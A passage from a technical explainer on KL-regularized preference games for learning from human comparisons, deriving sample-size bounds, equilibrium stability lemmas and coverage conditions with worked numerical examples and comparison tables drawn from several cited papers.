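s₁(1 − s₂)d − (1 − s₁)s₂d = (s₁ − s₂)d.

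The products of s₁ and s₂ cancel, so each player's best reply is the same whatever the other player does. If the reference policy gives A with probability r, then at the regularized equilibrium both players give A with probability

s = σ(logit r + ηd),

where logit r = log[r/(1 − r)] and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

A plug-in learner that estimates the payoff as d + e gives A with probability ŝ = σ(logit r + η(d + e)). By the best-reply identity, each player loses 1/η times the KL divergence between the learned policy and the equilibrium policy. Adding the two losses and expanding for small ηe gives

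regularized gap = (2/η) KL(ŝ ‖ s) ≈ η e² s(1 − s).

If r = 0.5, p = 0.6 and η = 1, then d = 0.2 and s = 0.550. If e = 0.1, the learner estimates that 65% of people prefer A, and ŝ = 0.574. The approximation gives a gap of 0.00248, and the exact value is 0.00246. Halving e to 0.05 cuts the gap to about a quarter, 0.00062. With n comparisons of A and B, e² averages 0.96/n, so the expected gap is about 0.24/n. That is about 0.0024 with 100 comparisons and 0.00024 with 1,000.

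Without the penalty, a player should always give A if d is positive and always give B if d is negative. The gap is therefore zero whenever the estimate of d has the right sign, even if its size is far off. If the sign is wrong, both players always give B, and each could gain d by switching to A. The gap is then 2d, or 0.4 when p = 0.6. The table gives the gap for three estimates of d when its true value is 0.2 and r = 0.5. The gap in each column is measured in that column's own game, with or without the penalty.

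| Estimate of d | η = 1 | η = 10 | η = 100 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0025 | 0.006 | Below 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.017 | Below 0.0001 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.022 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

At η = 1, the gap grows steadily with the error. At η = 100, the regularized learner behaves almost exactly like the unregularized one, losing almost nothing when the sign is right and nearly 2d when it is wrong. The approximation becomes less accurate as η grows. At η = 10, it gives 0.0105 for both of the first two rows, although the true gaps differ by a factor of almost three.

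For any fixed d, the unregularized learner's chance of getting the sign wrong falls exponentially in n, which is faster than 1/n. The slow rate comes from close contests. If d = 1/√n, the typical error is as large as d, so the learner gets the sign wrong about 16% of the time and the expected gap is about 0.32/√n. With 10,000 comparisons and d = 0.01, the expected gap is about 0.0032, compared with about 0.000025 in the regularized game at η = 1.

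The regularized learner is no better at identifying which response is more popular. Its target is to give A 50.25% of the time, and if it estimates d as −0.01 instead of 0.01, it gives A 49.75% of the time. This error adds little to the gap because the equilibrium hardly depends on which response is more popular. At η = 100, the equilibrium depends on it much more. The target is to give A 73% of the time, and the approximate expected gap rises to 0.002, close to the unregularized learner's.

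### Other penalties

The loss scales with the squared payoff error because the KL penalty makes the best reply change smoothly with the payoffs. Under other penalties the best reply changes differently, which affects where the payoff estimate has to be accurate. The penalty used so far, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is reverse KL. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), becomes infinite if the policy assigns zero probability to any response that the reference policy gives.

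In the two-response game with r = 0.5, d = 0.2 and η = 100, the reverse-KL equilibrium gives B about twice in a billion samples, whereas the forward-KL equilibrium gives it 2.4% of the time. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, use the general formula for a single learner, in which the best policy is

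π(y) = π_ref(y) / [η(λ − f(y))],

with λ larger than every score and chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1.

A third option is the chi-squared divergence, which averages (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference policy. Expanding the loss gives a squared-error term for each penalty, but the weight on each response depends on the penalty.

| Penalty | Weight on the squared error for response y | Weight relative to π_ref(y) if π gives y 25 times as often |
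|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | π_ref(y) | 1 |
| Reverse KL | π(y) | 25 |
| Forward KL | π(y)²/π_ref(y) | 625 |

With the chi-squared penalty, accuracy matters where the reference policy puts its probability. If the reference policy also produced the dataset, the learner is automatically accurate there. *Towards a Sharp Analysis* proves a general version for f-divergence penalties, which average a convex function of π/π_ref under the reference policy. If that function is strongly convex, meaning its curvature is always at least some constant α > 0, a plug-in learner needs about η/(αε) samples, with no coverage coefficient.

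The function for reverse KL is x log x, whose curvature approaches zero as x grows, so it does not qualify. The same paper reaches the fast rate for reverse KL by using pessimism. If every estimated score is too low, the squared-error term in the bound is largest at the true optimal policy, so the data need to cover only that policy. A lower bound in the paper shows that some dependence on this coverage is unavoidable.

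That argument fails for forward KL, because the corresponding term can rise or fall along the path even when every score is too low. The curvature of forward KL is also weak where the reference policy has little probability. If its rarest response has probability 1/10,000, a direct argument from strong convexity would multiply the sample size by about 10,000. In *Fast Rates*, Zhao and colleagues avoid this factor with a different proof based on convex duality. For pessimistic score estimates f̂, they show that

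loss ≤ 2η Σ [π*(y)²/π_ref(y)] (f(y) − f̂(y))²,

where π* is the optimal policy. If C is the largest ratio of π* to π_ref, this is at most 2ηC² times the mean squared error under the reference policy. With S prompts, A responses and separate score estimates for each pair, the learner needs about ηC²SA/ε samples. The previous best result for forward KL was a 1/ε² bound. *Fast Rates* also proves that some problems require about ηSA/ε samples, which matches the upper bound except for the factor of C². Since these hard problems all use an even spread as the reference policy, whether C² is necessary remains open.

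Zhao and colleagues warn that a strictly convex penalty does not always give a fast rate. Their proof relies on pessimistic estimates and a property of the logarithm in forward KL. They note that the optimistic estimates common in online learning would reverse a sign the proof depends on. Their results are for a single learner, so they do not establish a fast rate for forward-KL preference games.

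### Choosing comparisons during learning

An online learner chooses which responses to compare as it goes. Researchers usually measure its performance by regret, the sum of its gaps over T rounds. If the gap after t rounds is 1/√t, the regret after a million rounds is about 2,000. If the gap is 1/t, the regret grows like log T and is about 14 after a million rounds.

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves a regret bound of this kind for a single learner. *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nayak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends it to games. In its one-step games, each payoff is a weighted sum of known features with k unknown weights. Each round, the algorithm fits the payoffs by least squares and solves the fitted regularized game. It then adds an uncertainty bonus to player 1's payoffs,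 computes player 1's best reply to player 2's fitted equilibrium policy, and samples from that pair of policies. It does the same for player 2, with the bonus subtracted.

In each of these pairs, one player's policy stays fixed, so the other's best reply is a softmax. Nayak and colleagues use this to bound the regret by η times the sum of the squared bonuses, whereas the standard analysis sums the bonuses themselves. Since a bonus shrinks roughly like one over the square root of the amount of relevant data, squaring it turns regret of about k√T into about ηk² log² T. Both bounds hold for the same algorithm, so it needs about k²/ε² or ηk²/ε samples, whichever is smaller, to come within ε of equilibrium. The second is again smaller when ε is below 1/η.

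Wu and colleagues also proved logarithmic regret for preference games, using a simpler algorithm with no bonus. In each round, the algorithm compares a response from the current plug-in policy with one from the reference policy. However, their bound contains a factor of e^η, which is about 22,000 at η = 10, whereas the fast bound of Nayak and colleagues grows only linearly with η.

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) nearly determines the best possible regret for a single learner choosing among K options over T rounds. When η is below √(T/K), the upper bound is of order ηK log² T and the lower bound is of order ηK log T. Above that threshold, the regret is about √(KT) regardless of η. With 10 options and 100,000 rounds, the threshold is η = 100.

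Logarithmic regularized regret does not guarantee low ordinary regret, as Ji and colleagues note. In the two-response game at η = 1, even a learner with zero regularized regret gives the less popular response 45% of the time.

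## How equilibrium stability keeps the error where the data are

In a game, both players' policies come from the fitted payoffs, so an estimation error changes both the opponent's policy and how each player responds to it. If the learned policies move toward responses that the dataset hardly contains, the payoff errors there may be large, and squaring them doesn't help. Ye and colleagues addressed this with a lower bound on the payoffs. Zhang and colleagues instead prove that the regularized equilibrium moves far only if the fitted payoffs are wrong against the true equilibrium policy. The data then have to cover deviations from that policy pair, regardless of where the learned policies end up.

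### The algorithm and the two gaps

Let g*(x, y₁, y₂) be player 1's true average payoff when the players give responses y₁ and y₂ to prompt x. It lies between −1 and 1, and in a preference game it equals 2P − 1. Each label in the dataset is this payoff plus random noise. The algorithm has two steps:

1. From a finite class G of candidate payoff functions, pick the function ĝ with the smallest sum of squared differences from the labels.
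2. Solve the KL-regularized game with ĝ in place of g*, and output its equilibrium policies π̂₁ and π̂₂.

This plug-in learner uses no version space or uncertainty bonus. Wu and colleagues had already proved a fast rate for a plug-in method under a different coverage condition. The second step assumes an exact solution to the fitted game, though the same paper also analyzes an approximate self-play method.

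The duality gap has one part for each player, and the same argument bounds both. Player 2's part is the amount by which player 1's best possible payoff against π̂₂ exceeds the equilibrium value. Zhang and colleagues split it by adding and subtracting the payoff of the true equilibrium policy π₁* against π̂₂:

Gap₁ = max over π of J(π, π̂₂) − J(π₁*, π̂₂)

Gap₂ = J(π₁*, π̂₂) − J(π₁*, π₂*).

Here J uses the true payoffs. Gap₁ is what player 1 gains by exploiting π̂₂ instead of playing π₁*, and Gap₂ is what π̂₂ concedes to π₁*. Each compares a best reply with another policy against the same opponent, so the best-reply identity turns both into KL divergences:

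Gap₁ = (1/η) KL(π₁* ‖ best reply to π̂₂)

Gap₂ = (1/η) KL(π̂₂ ‖ π₂*).

Both policies in Gap₁ are softmax replies under the true payoffs, one to π₂* and the other to π̂₂. Their logits differ by at most η‖π̂₂ − π₂*‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences in probability over all responses. The softmax inequality then gives

Gap₁ ≤ (η/2) ‖π̂₂ − π₂*‖₁².

In Gap₂, the logits differ for two reasons. The policy π̂₂ is a reply to π̂₁ under the fitted payoffs, while π₂* is a reply to π₁* under the true ones. Zhang and colleagues separate the change of opponent from the payoff error by adding and subtracting the fitted payoff against π₁*. This gives

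Gap₂ ≤ 2η ‖π̂₁ − π₁*‖₁² + 2η × (largest payoff error against π₁*)².

This bound averages the payoff error over the true equilibrium policy, and the coverage assumption can control that average. The rest of the bound depends on how far the learned policies are from the true equilibrium.

### How far the equilibrium can move

For one prompt, let G_x be the matrix of true payoffs, and stack the two players' policies into a single vector π = (π₁, π₂). The saddle-point operator is

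F(π) = Mπ + (1/η)∇R(π), with Mπ = (−G_xπ₂, G_xᵀπ₁),

where R is the sum of the two KL divergences from the reference policy and ∇ denotes the gradient. The first half of F contains the slopes of player 1's loss and the second half those of player 2's. At the equilibrium π*, all the slopes in each half are equal, because otherwise a player could gain by moving probability from one response to another. Changes in a player's probabilities add up to zero, so the inner product of F(π*) with any change of policy is zero.

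The KL penalty makes F strongly monotone, meaning that for any two policy pairs

⟨F(π) − F(π′), π − π′⟩ ≥ (1/(2η)) ‖π − π′‖₁².

The angle brackets denote the inner product, and the distance on the right is the sum of both players' changes. The payoff part of F contributes nothing to the left side, as explained below. For each player, the KL part contributes 1/η times the sum of the KL divergences between the player's two policies in both directions. By Pinsker's inequality, each divergence is at least half the squared distance between the policies, so each player contributes at least 1/η times its own squared distance. Combining the players introduces the factor of 1/2, because the sum of two squares is at least half the square of the sum.

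Now let δ = π̂ − π* be the difference between the learned and true equilibria. Strong monotonicity bounds ‖δ‖₁² in terms of F(π̂) − F(π*). Both equilibrium conditions let Zhang and colleagues remove F(π*) and subtract the corresponding operator for the fitted game, evaluated at π̂. The KL parts cancel, leaving

(1/(2η)) ‖δ‖₁² ≤ ⟨ΔM π̂, δ⟩,

where ΔM is the true M minus the fitted one. This still measures the payoff error against the learned policies, which may be where data are thin. Writing π̂ as π* + δ splits the right side into ⟨ΔM π*, δ⟩ and ⟨ΔM δ, δ⟩. The second term is quadratic in the policy difference and involves errors on pairs where both players have left the equilibrium. It is always zero.

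A game with two options per player is enough to check this. Let the payoff errors be a and b in the first row and c and d in the second. Suppose player 1 moves probability s from its second option to its first, and player 2 moves probability t in the same way. The quadratic term has one part from each player:

Player 1: −st(a − b − c + d)

Player 2: +st(a − b − c + d).

If the errors are 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with s = 0.1 and t = 0.2, the parts are −0.008 and +0.008. Any error that makes a joint move look better for player 1 makes it look equally worse for player 2. This property, called skew-symmetry, holds in every two-player zero-sum game, even when the payoffs are not preferences.

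The remaining term, ⟨ΔM π*, δ⟩, is at most ‖δ‖₁ times the largest entry of ΔM π* in absolute value. Dividing by ‖δ‖₁ gives the stability lemma:

‖π̂ − π*‖₁ ≤ 2η U(x).

For each response that either player could give, we can average its payoff error over the opponent's true equilibrium policy. The unilateral estimation error, U(x), is the largest absolute value of these averages.

In the earlier two-response game with an even reference policy and η = 1, the true payoff of A against B was 0.2 and the estimate was 0.3. The equilibrium policy gives A 55% of the time, so the average error is 0.045 for A and −0.055 for B. The lemma therefore limits the total policy change to 0.110, and the actual change is 0.098. Without the penalty, no such bound exists. If the payoff of A changes from 0.01 to −0.01, both players switch from always giving A to always giving B, which is the largest possible change.

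### Where other stability bounds measure the error

Part of this argument works for penalties other than KL. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, use a preference game to decide which AI systems are best for a given prompt or task. They prove that the equilibrium policy moves by at most 1/κ times the payoff error against the other equilibrium, where κ measures the penalty's curvature. Their smoothness assumption excludes the KL penalty, but KL has κ = 1/η, and substituting this into their formula gives the same total of 2η for two players. A fast rate for other penalties would also require replacing the steps that use the softmax formula to bound Gap₁ and Gap₂.

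The data a bound requires depend on where it measures the payoff error. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* bounds the KL divergence between the true and estimated equilibria by the squared maximum error in the payoffs, so a bad estimate for any pair of responses can make the bound large. For any strongly convex penalty, Lee and colleagues bound player 1's shortfall by a squared error at the learned policy, with a coefficient that grows linearly with η. This suits an online learner, which can collect comparisons from its current policy. A learner with a fixed dataset cannot collect new comparisons, so Zhang and colleagues use skew-symmetry to measure the error at the true equilibrium instead.

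### Coverage for structured payoff functions

The learner knows only that ĝ is accurate on average over the data. To extend this to unilateral deviations, Zhang and colleagues apply a version of the D² coefficient from *Sharp Analysis* to each comparison. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂,

D²(x, y₁, y₂) = max over g, h in G of [g(x, y₁, y₂) − h(x, y₁, y₂)]² / E_data[(g − h)²].

Here E_data is the average over comparisons drawn from the data distribution. The unilateral coverage coefficient C_uni is the largest average of D² when one player follows its equilibrium policy and the other can follow any policy. The average of U(x)² over prompts is therefore at most C_uni times the mean squared error on the data.

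With a separate estimate for each pair of responses, D² is again 1 divided by the pair's probability in the data, so it is infinite for a pair that the behavior policy never produces. For single-learner problems where the payoff is a weighted sum of k known features, Zhao and colleagues give the formula D² = φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, where φ is the feature vector and Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the data. The same formula applies to comparisons when φ describes a pair of responses. D² can then be small even for a pair that never appears, if the data contain similar feature values.

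Suppose a prompt has 100 possible responses, which make 10,000 ordered pairs. Averaged over the data's own distribution, D² is 10,000 if each pair has its own payoff, but only 20 if the payoff depends on 20 features. This is why a structured class can need far fewer comparisons. In both cases D² exceeds the raw probability ratio, which is 1 when the policies of interest are the ones that collected the data. Zhao and colleagues point out that neither measure bounds the other up to a constant in general.

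The improvement also relies on the assumption that G contains the true payoff function. If the chosen features miss whatever makes an unusual response bad, D² may be small even when the estimate for that response is badly wrong.

### The dependence on η

Substituting the stability lemma into the bounds for the two gaps gives

Gap₁ + Gap₂ ≤ (2η + 10η³) E[U(x)²].

Combining this with C_uni and the fast rate of least squares gives the theorem of Zhang and colleagues. With |G| candidate functions and probability at least 1 − δ, the regularized duality gap is at most a constant times

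(η + η³) C_uni log(|G|/δ) / n.

The term linear in η is the same kind of loss that payoff error causes for a single learner. The η³ term comes from the players' responses to each other. Payoff errors move the equilibrium by up to 2ηU(x), so the squared distance contributes a factor of η². The loss is proportional to η times this squared distance, because the best-reply bound divides the squared change in logits, which is of order η², by η.

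The cubic term matters at ordinary penalty strengths. Using details in the paper's appendix, we can work out that the mean squared error is at most about 43 log(4|G|/δ)/n. The table uses this bound to compare the theorem with the pessimistic bound of Ye and colleagues for a million candidates, δ = 0.05, a coverage coefficient of 25 and a target shortfall of 0.01 for one player. The shortfall and η refer to payoffs between 0 and 1, so the calculation halves η and doubles the shortfall before applying the theorem.

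| η | KL coefficient 1/η | Comparisons, plug-in bound | Comparisons, pessimistic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.2 million | 134 million |
| 5 | 0.2 | 157 million | 134 million |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.2 billion | 134 million |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.2 trillion | 134 million |

The plug-in bound is much smaller than the other bound at η = 1 but slightly larger at η = 5. At η = 10, it is smaller only when the shortfall is below about 0.001. The comparison assumes that both coverage coefficients equal 25, although the papers define them differently.

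These are upper bounds, and the plug-in figures are probably too high. In a preference game, both players learn the same policy if the fitted payoffs are antisymmetric, so each accounts for only half of the distance in the stability lemma. Using this and rounding less in the proof reduces the coefficient from 2η + 10η³ to η³ + η² + η/2, which is still cubic in η. At η = 10, the requirement falls to about 148 million comparisons, close to the pessimistic figure.

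Zhang and colleagues do not prove that a factor of η³ is unavoidable. For a single learner with a KL penalty, the lower bound of Zhao and colleagues grows only linearly with η when the fast rate applies, so the right power of η for games is still unknown. Polynomial growth is still a large improvement on some other plug-in analyses. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) measures the error with one player following the reference policy. Its bound on online regret in general preference games includes a factor of ηe^(3η), which is about 20 at η = 1 and 16 million at η = 5.

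### Deviations to very rare responses

U(x) is a maximum over every response that the reference policy can produce, however rarely. Chen and colleagues explain in their extension to games with several steps that each term corresponds to one player always giving a particular response while the opponent keeps to its equilibrium policy. Unilateral coverage therefore has to include a player who always gives the rarest response.

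Suppose the reference policy also collected the data and gives one response, R, once in 10,000 samples. If the learner estimates each payoff separately, C_uni is at least 10,000, because always giving R is one of the deviations it must cover. But at moderate η, no regularized best reply comes close to always giving R. With payoffs between −1 and 1, Zhang and colleagues show that the learned equilibrium gives any response at most e^(2η) times as often as the reference policy does. At η = 1, this factor is about 7.4, so R's probability stays below 0.08%.

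The proof can therefore greatly overstate the damage from an error on R. Suppose all the other responses are equally good and R has a true payoff of −1 against each of them, but the learner estimates it as +1. Then U(x) is about 2, and at η = 1 the stability lemma limits the total policy change to about 4, which is no limit. The error only raises R's probability from about 0.004% to 0.027%, with a total policy change of about 0.0009 and a regularized gap of about 0.0006. At η = 5, the e^(2η) limit is about 22,000, so it no longer rules out a policy that gives R most of the time.

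Zhang and colleagues assume unilateral coverage and do not weaken it. They cite Cui and Du's proof that it is necessary, but the games in that proof have no KL penalty, so nothing stops a player from always giving a rare response. In the regularized game, the need to cover such deviations comes from Zhang and colleagues' own proof, which takes a maximum and so counts an error on a rare response as heavily as the same error on a common one.

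## Coverage measured against the reference policy

Six months before Zhang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found a way to give less weight to errors on very rare responses. Their proof averages each error over a policy that the KL penalty keeps near the reference policy. Their theorem therefore requires data only on comparisons between two responses that the reference policy would produce, but the number of comparisons required grows exponentially with η.

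### How far the policies can move

The softmax formula for a best reply, π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(ηf(y))/Z, keeps every such policy within a fixed factor of the reference policy. If win rates lie between 0 and 1, then exp(ηf(y)) lies between 1 and e^η. Z is the average of these factors under the reference policy, so it lies in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives

e^(−η) ≤ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ e^η.

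Wu and colleagues build all their results on this inequality. It holds for the true equilibrium, the equilibrium of any fitted game, and the best reply to any opponent. It holds even if the fitted preferences are badly wrong, as long as the fitted win rates stay between 0 and 1. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the limits become e^(−2η) and e^(2η).

At η = 1, an equilibrium policy gives any response at most 2.72 times as often as the reference policy does. This limit applies to the whole response, however long it is.

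Policies often move much less than this limit allows. In the three-response cycle at η = 10, the limit is about 22,000, but the largest change in a response's probability is from 0.20 to 0.30, a factor of 1.5. If the win rates against the equilibrium policy differ by at most w, the ratio is at most e^(ηw). Here they differ by about six percentage points, and the bound is 1.9.

The ratio limit allows a proof to replace an unknown policy with the reference policy. If two players follow any policies of the softmax form, each pair of responses is at most e^(2η) times as likely as when both players follow the reference policy, because each player contributes a factor of at most e^η. The fitted function's mean squared error under the two policies is therefore at most e^(2η) times its error under the reference pair, or about 7.4 times at η = 1.

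### The theorem and its proof

Wu and colleagues use a plug-in learner, which fits a preference function P̂ to n comparisons by maximum likelihood over a finite class of N candidates and outputs the equilibrium policy of the fitted game. If the class contains the true preference function P, then with probability at least 1 − δ, player 1's shortfall is at most ε when

n ≥ 8η(e^(2η) + 4η²e^(8η)) C log(N/δ)/ε.

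C is the reference coverage coefficient, the largest probability ratio when both players follow the reference policy. If the reference policy produced both responses in every comparison, C = 1 and the theorem needs no further assumption about coverage.

Let π̂ be the learned policy and b its most damaging opponent under the true preferences. The first steps of the proof reduce the shortfall to a single-learner problem and give

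shortfall ≤ η E[(P̂(y ≻ π̂) − P(y ≻ b))²],

where y comes from some policy q of the softmax form. The two win rates inside the square differ in both the preference function and the opponent. Adding and subtracting P̂(y ≻ b) separates these differences and bounds the shortfall by the sum of two terms:

Error in the preferences: 2η E[(P̂(y ≻ b) − P(y ≻ b))²]

Change of opponent: 2η E[(P̂(y ≻ b) − P̂(y ≻ π̂))²].

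The first term involves responses from the policies q and b. Both are within a factor of e^η of the reference policy, so the term is at most 2ηe^(2η) times the mean squared error under the reference pair.

The second term depends on how far b is from π̂. Both are softmax replies to π̂, but b uses the true preferences and π̂ uses the fitted ones, so they can differ only if P̂ is wrong about comparisons with π̂. Wu and colleagues show that the total change in probability between them is at most 2ηe^(4η) times the average absolute error under the reference pair. Squaring this bound gives the factor 4η²e^(8η) in the theorem.

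Finally, the mean squared error under the reference pair is at most C times the error on the data distribution, and for maximum likelihood the latter is at most 4 log(N/δ)/n. Multiplying the factors gives the stated sample size. Zhang and colleagues use skew-symmetry to show that errors under the learned policy cancel, but this proof doesn't require that step because those errors can be measured under the reference policy.

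Wu and colleagues also prove a version for the Bradley–Terry model with scores between 0 and 1. It needs 6ηe^(2η+1) C log(N/δ)/ε comparisons, where N is now the number of candidate score functions and ε is the shortfall in regularized reward. Comparisons cannot reveal an error that is the same for every response's score, but such an error is harmless. The proof removes it by measuring each response's error relative to the average error under the reference policy. The e^(8η) term disappears because there is no opponent to respond. At η = 1, the factor before C falls from about 95,000 to about 120.

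### The size of the constants

Much of the exponential growth in η in the preference-game theorem comes from loose bounds in the change-of-opponent step. Wu and colleagues bound the normalizing constants of the two softmax policies separately, which introduces several extra factors of e^η.

A tighter bound comes from moving the payoffs gradually from the fitted values to the true ones. At each point on this path, the policy's total rate of change is at most η times the root-mean-square payoff error under the current policy. That policy and π̂ are each within a factor of e^η of the reference policy, so the squared total change is at most η²e^(2η) times the mean squared error under the reference pair. Changing the opponent's policy also changes a win rate by at most half the total change in probability. The factor before C then becomes 8ηe^(2η)(1 + η²/4).

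| η | KL coefficient 1/η | Factor in the theorem | Factor with less rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 95,000 | 74 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.3 billion | 1,700 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 9 × 10²⁰ | 6.4 million |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.8 × 10³⁹ | 1.0 × 10¹² |
| 20 | 0.05 | 8 × 10⁷⁴ | 4 × 10²¹ |

At η = 1, with a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, the published theorem requires about 160 million comparisons for a shortfall of 0.01. The bound with less rounding requires about 124,000. The slow bound of Ye and colleagues requires 5.4 million if its coverage coefficient is also 1, although that coefficient covers more policy pairs and would usually be larger. So the bound with less rounding improves on the slow bound at η = 1, but the published constant is too large to show this. At η = 10, even the bound with less rounding is far too large to be useful.

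The constants are small at η = 0.1, but learning can also improve little on the reference policy. The reference policy wins exactly half its comparisons against itself, so by Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, it falls short of the optimum in the regularized game by at most η/8. A developer who collects no data and keeps the reference policy is therefore within 0.0125 of the optimum at η = 0.1. At η = 1 the bound is 0.125, which leaves more room for improvement.

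Training runs tend to use much weaker penalties. Ye and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.1 in their experiments, and Huang and colleagues used 0.05 and 0.005 in their summarization experiments. If payoffs ranged from 0 to 1, these coefficients would correspond to η = 10, 20 and 200.

The ratio limit depends on η multiplied by the range of payoffs. Bradley–Terry scores can range well beyond 0 to 1. If they span five points, a KL coefficient of 0.1 allows ratios up to e^50, the same limit as η = 50 gives in a preference game. Ye and colleagues cite ratios from RLHF training that averaged more than e^25. A softmax policy in a game with payoffs from 0 to 1 could reach such ratios only if η were at least 25. These few examples do not represent all training practice, but they are all far outside the range where the theorem gives a practical sample size.

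### How much of the growth is unavoidable

Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the exponential factors are fundamental. A small example shows that a plug-in learner cannot avoid them completely.

Suppose the reference policy produces the data by choosing between two responses, a common one A and a rare one R, and gives R with probability r. Everyone prefers A. The learner considers two preference functions, the true one and one under which everyone prefers R. If the dataset never compares A with R, both functions fit it equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. With n comparisons and r = 1/(2n), the dataset lacks this comparison about 37% of the time.

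The wrong function leads the learner to give R about e^(η/2) times as often as the reference policy does. The learner's shortfall is about re^(η/2)(1 − 1/η) when this is small, or about 67/n at η = 10 and 10,500/n at η = 20. Neither poor coverage nor a complicated function class explains the increase, since C = 1 and there are only two candidate functions. The sample size this learner needs grows at least as fast as e^(η/2), while the bound with less rounding grows roughly like e^(2η).

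In *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, Liu (2026) proves a related failure for a single learner that observes rewards. The reference policy chooses a main option half the time and divides the other half equally among many rare ones. The main option succeeds with probability 3/4 and each rare option with probability 1/2. There are about as many rare options as choices in the dataset, so the learner sees each rare option about once. Many succeed on their only trial, and a plug-in learner rates them above the main option.

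With payoffs from 0 to 1, Liu's conditions hold at η = 40 with 10,000 rare options. The plug-in learner then loses at least 9% of the highest possible payoff on average, even though the data came from the reference policy. On the same problems, the loss of Liu's pessimistic learner approaches zero as the dataset grows.

Even with the best possible method, the number of samples needed still depends on the ratio between the optimal and reference policies. For a single learner with K options and data from the reference policy, Liu reports that the best rate is known to be about ηKC*/ε samples at small ε, where C* is the largest ratio of the optimal policy to the reference policy. C* can approach e^η when the reference policy very rarely picks the best option, but it stays near 1 when the optimal policy is close to the reference policy.

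### Three coverage conditions

*Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) introduced a third way to measure coverage. It studies games that can have many players, where a single function approximately tracks each player's gain from deviating. Its reference-anchored unilateral condition requires the data to cover every case where one player follows any policy while the others follow the reference policy.

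With two players, the reference-anchored condition implies the reference coverage of Wu and colleagues. The deviating player can choose the reference policy, so the data must already cover the reference pair. The reverse does not hold, because the reference-anchored condition also requires the data to cover a deviating player who always gives a very rare response.

Suppose the reference policy gives three responses with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The two rare responses are equally good, and each beats the common one 90% of the time. At η = 1, the regularized equilibrium is about (0.970, 0.015, 0.015). The table gives the largest probability ratio under each condition for two datasets.

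| Condition | Policy pairs that the data must cover | Data from the reference policy | Data from an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral coverage | One player at the equilibrium, the other anywhere | 148 | 8.7 |
| Reference-anchored | One player at the reference policy, the other anywhere | 100 | 8.8 |
| Reference coverage | Both players at the reference policy | 1 | 8.6 |

When the data come from the reference policy, a player who always gives one rare response gives it 100 times as often as it appears in the dataset. This deviation alone makes the reference-anchored coefficient 100. For unilateral coverage, the opponent also gives the rare responses about 1.48 times as often as the reference policy does, which raises the coefficient to 148. Reference coverage does not include these deviations, so its coefficient is 1. When the data come from an even mixture, no response is rare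 in the dataset, and the three conditions almost coincide.

In 1,000 comparisons from the reference policy, each rare response is paired with the common one about 20 times. The two rare responses are paired with each other only about once in 5,000 comparisons, so the learner may have almost no information about which is better. This matters little at η = 1, because no equilibrium policy can give either rare response a probability above e^η × 0.01, or about 2.7%. Once η exceeds log 100, or about 4.6, this limit is greater than 1 and no longer helps.

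The reference-anchored condition is stronger because of how the proof measures payoff errors. Chen and Zhang's later paper on games without a zero-sum structure, *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, bounds the loss by the largest squared error over a player's possible responses. Controlling that maximum requires data on a player who always gives the response whose payoff is estimated worst. Wu and colleagues instead average the error over a softmax policy, and the ratio limit connects that average to the reference policy.

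### Covering the optimum and covering the reference

Wu and colleagues say their result needs only single-policy coverage. In offline learning, that phrase usually means coverage of the optimal policy, but their theorem uses coverage of the reference policy. With a KL penalty, the two requirements differ by at most a factor that depends on η.

Let μ be the policy that produced the data. For any response,

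π*(y)/μ(y) = [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] × [π_ref(y)/μ(y)].

The first ratio on the right lies between e^(−η) and e^η, so data that cover the reference policy with coefficient C cover the regularized optimum with a coefficient of at most e^η C. Likewise, data that cover the regularized optimum with coefficient C cover the reference policy with a coefficient of at most e^η C. When both players move from the reference policy to the equilibrium, the factor becomes e^(2η).

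The same reasoning applies to the two unilateral conditions, which share a set of deviations and differ only in whether the other player follows the equilibrium or the reference policy. In a two-player game, their coefficients therefore differ by at most a factor of e^η. In the table, they are 148 and 100 with data from the reference policy. At η = 10, this factor is about 22,000, so converting one coefficient into the other may not help much in practice.

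Unilateral coverage also implies reference coverage, with a coefficient at most e^η times as large, so reference coverage is the weakest of the three conditions up to this factor. Reference coverage does not imply either unilateral condition with a factor that depends only on η, because the rarest response can be arbitrarily rare.

### Whether a developer can check the condition

Chen and Zhang argue that measuring coverage against the reference policy makes it verifiable. The reference policy, unlike the equilibrium, is known before learning, which they say lets a developer estimate the coverage coefficient from data.

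The reference policy provides only one of the two probabilities needed for the ratio. The other is the probability of each response under the policy that produced the data, and Chen and Zhang describe that distribution as unknown. A developer who generated the responses with a saved model can compute their probabilities, but if the responses came from people or an unavailable model, the developer would have to estimate the probabilities, which is very hard for long texts.

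Even with both models available, sampling cannot establish an upper bound on the coefficient, because it is a maximum over all possible prompts and responses. Suppose a response has probability one in a million under the reference policy and one in a billion under the data-collecting policy. Its ratio is 1,000, but a sample of 10,000 responses from the reference policy has only about a 1% chance of containing it. Sampling can still estimate typical ratios and reveal obvious mismatches.

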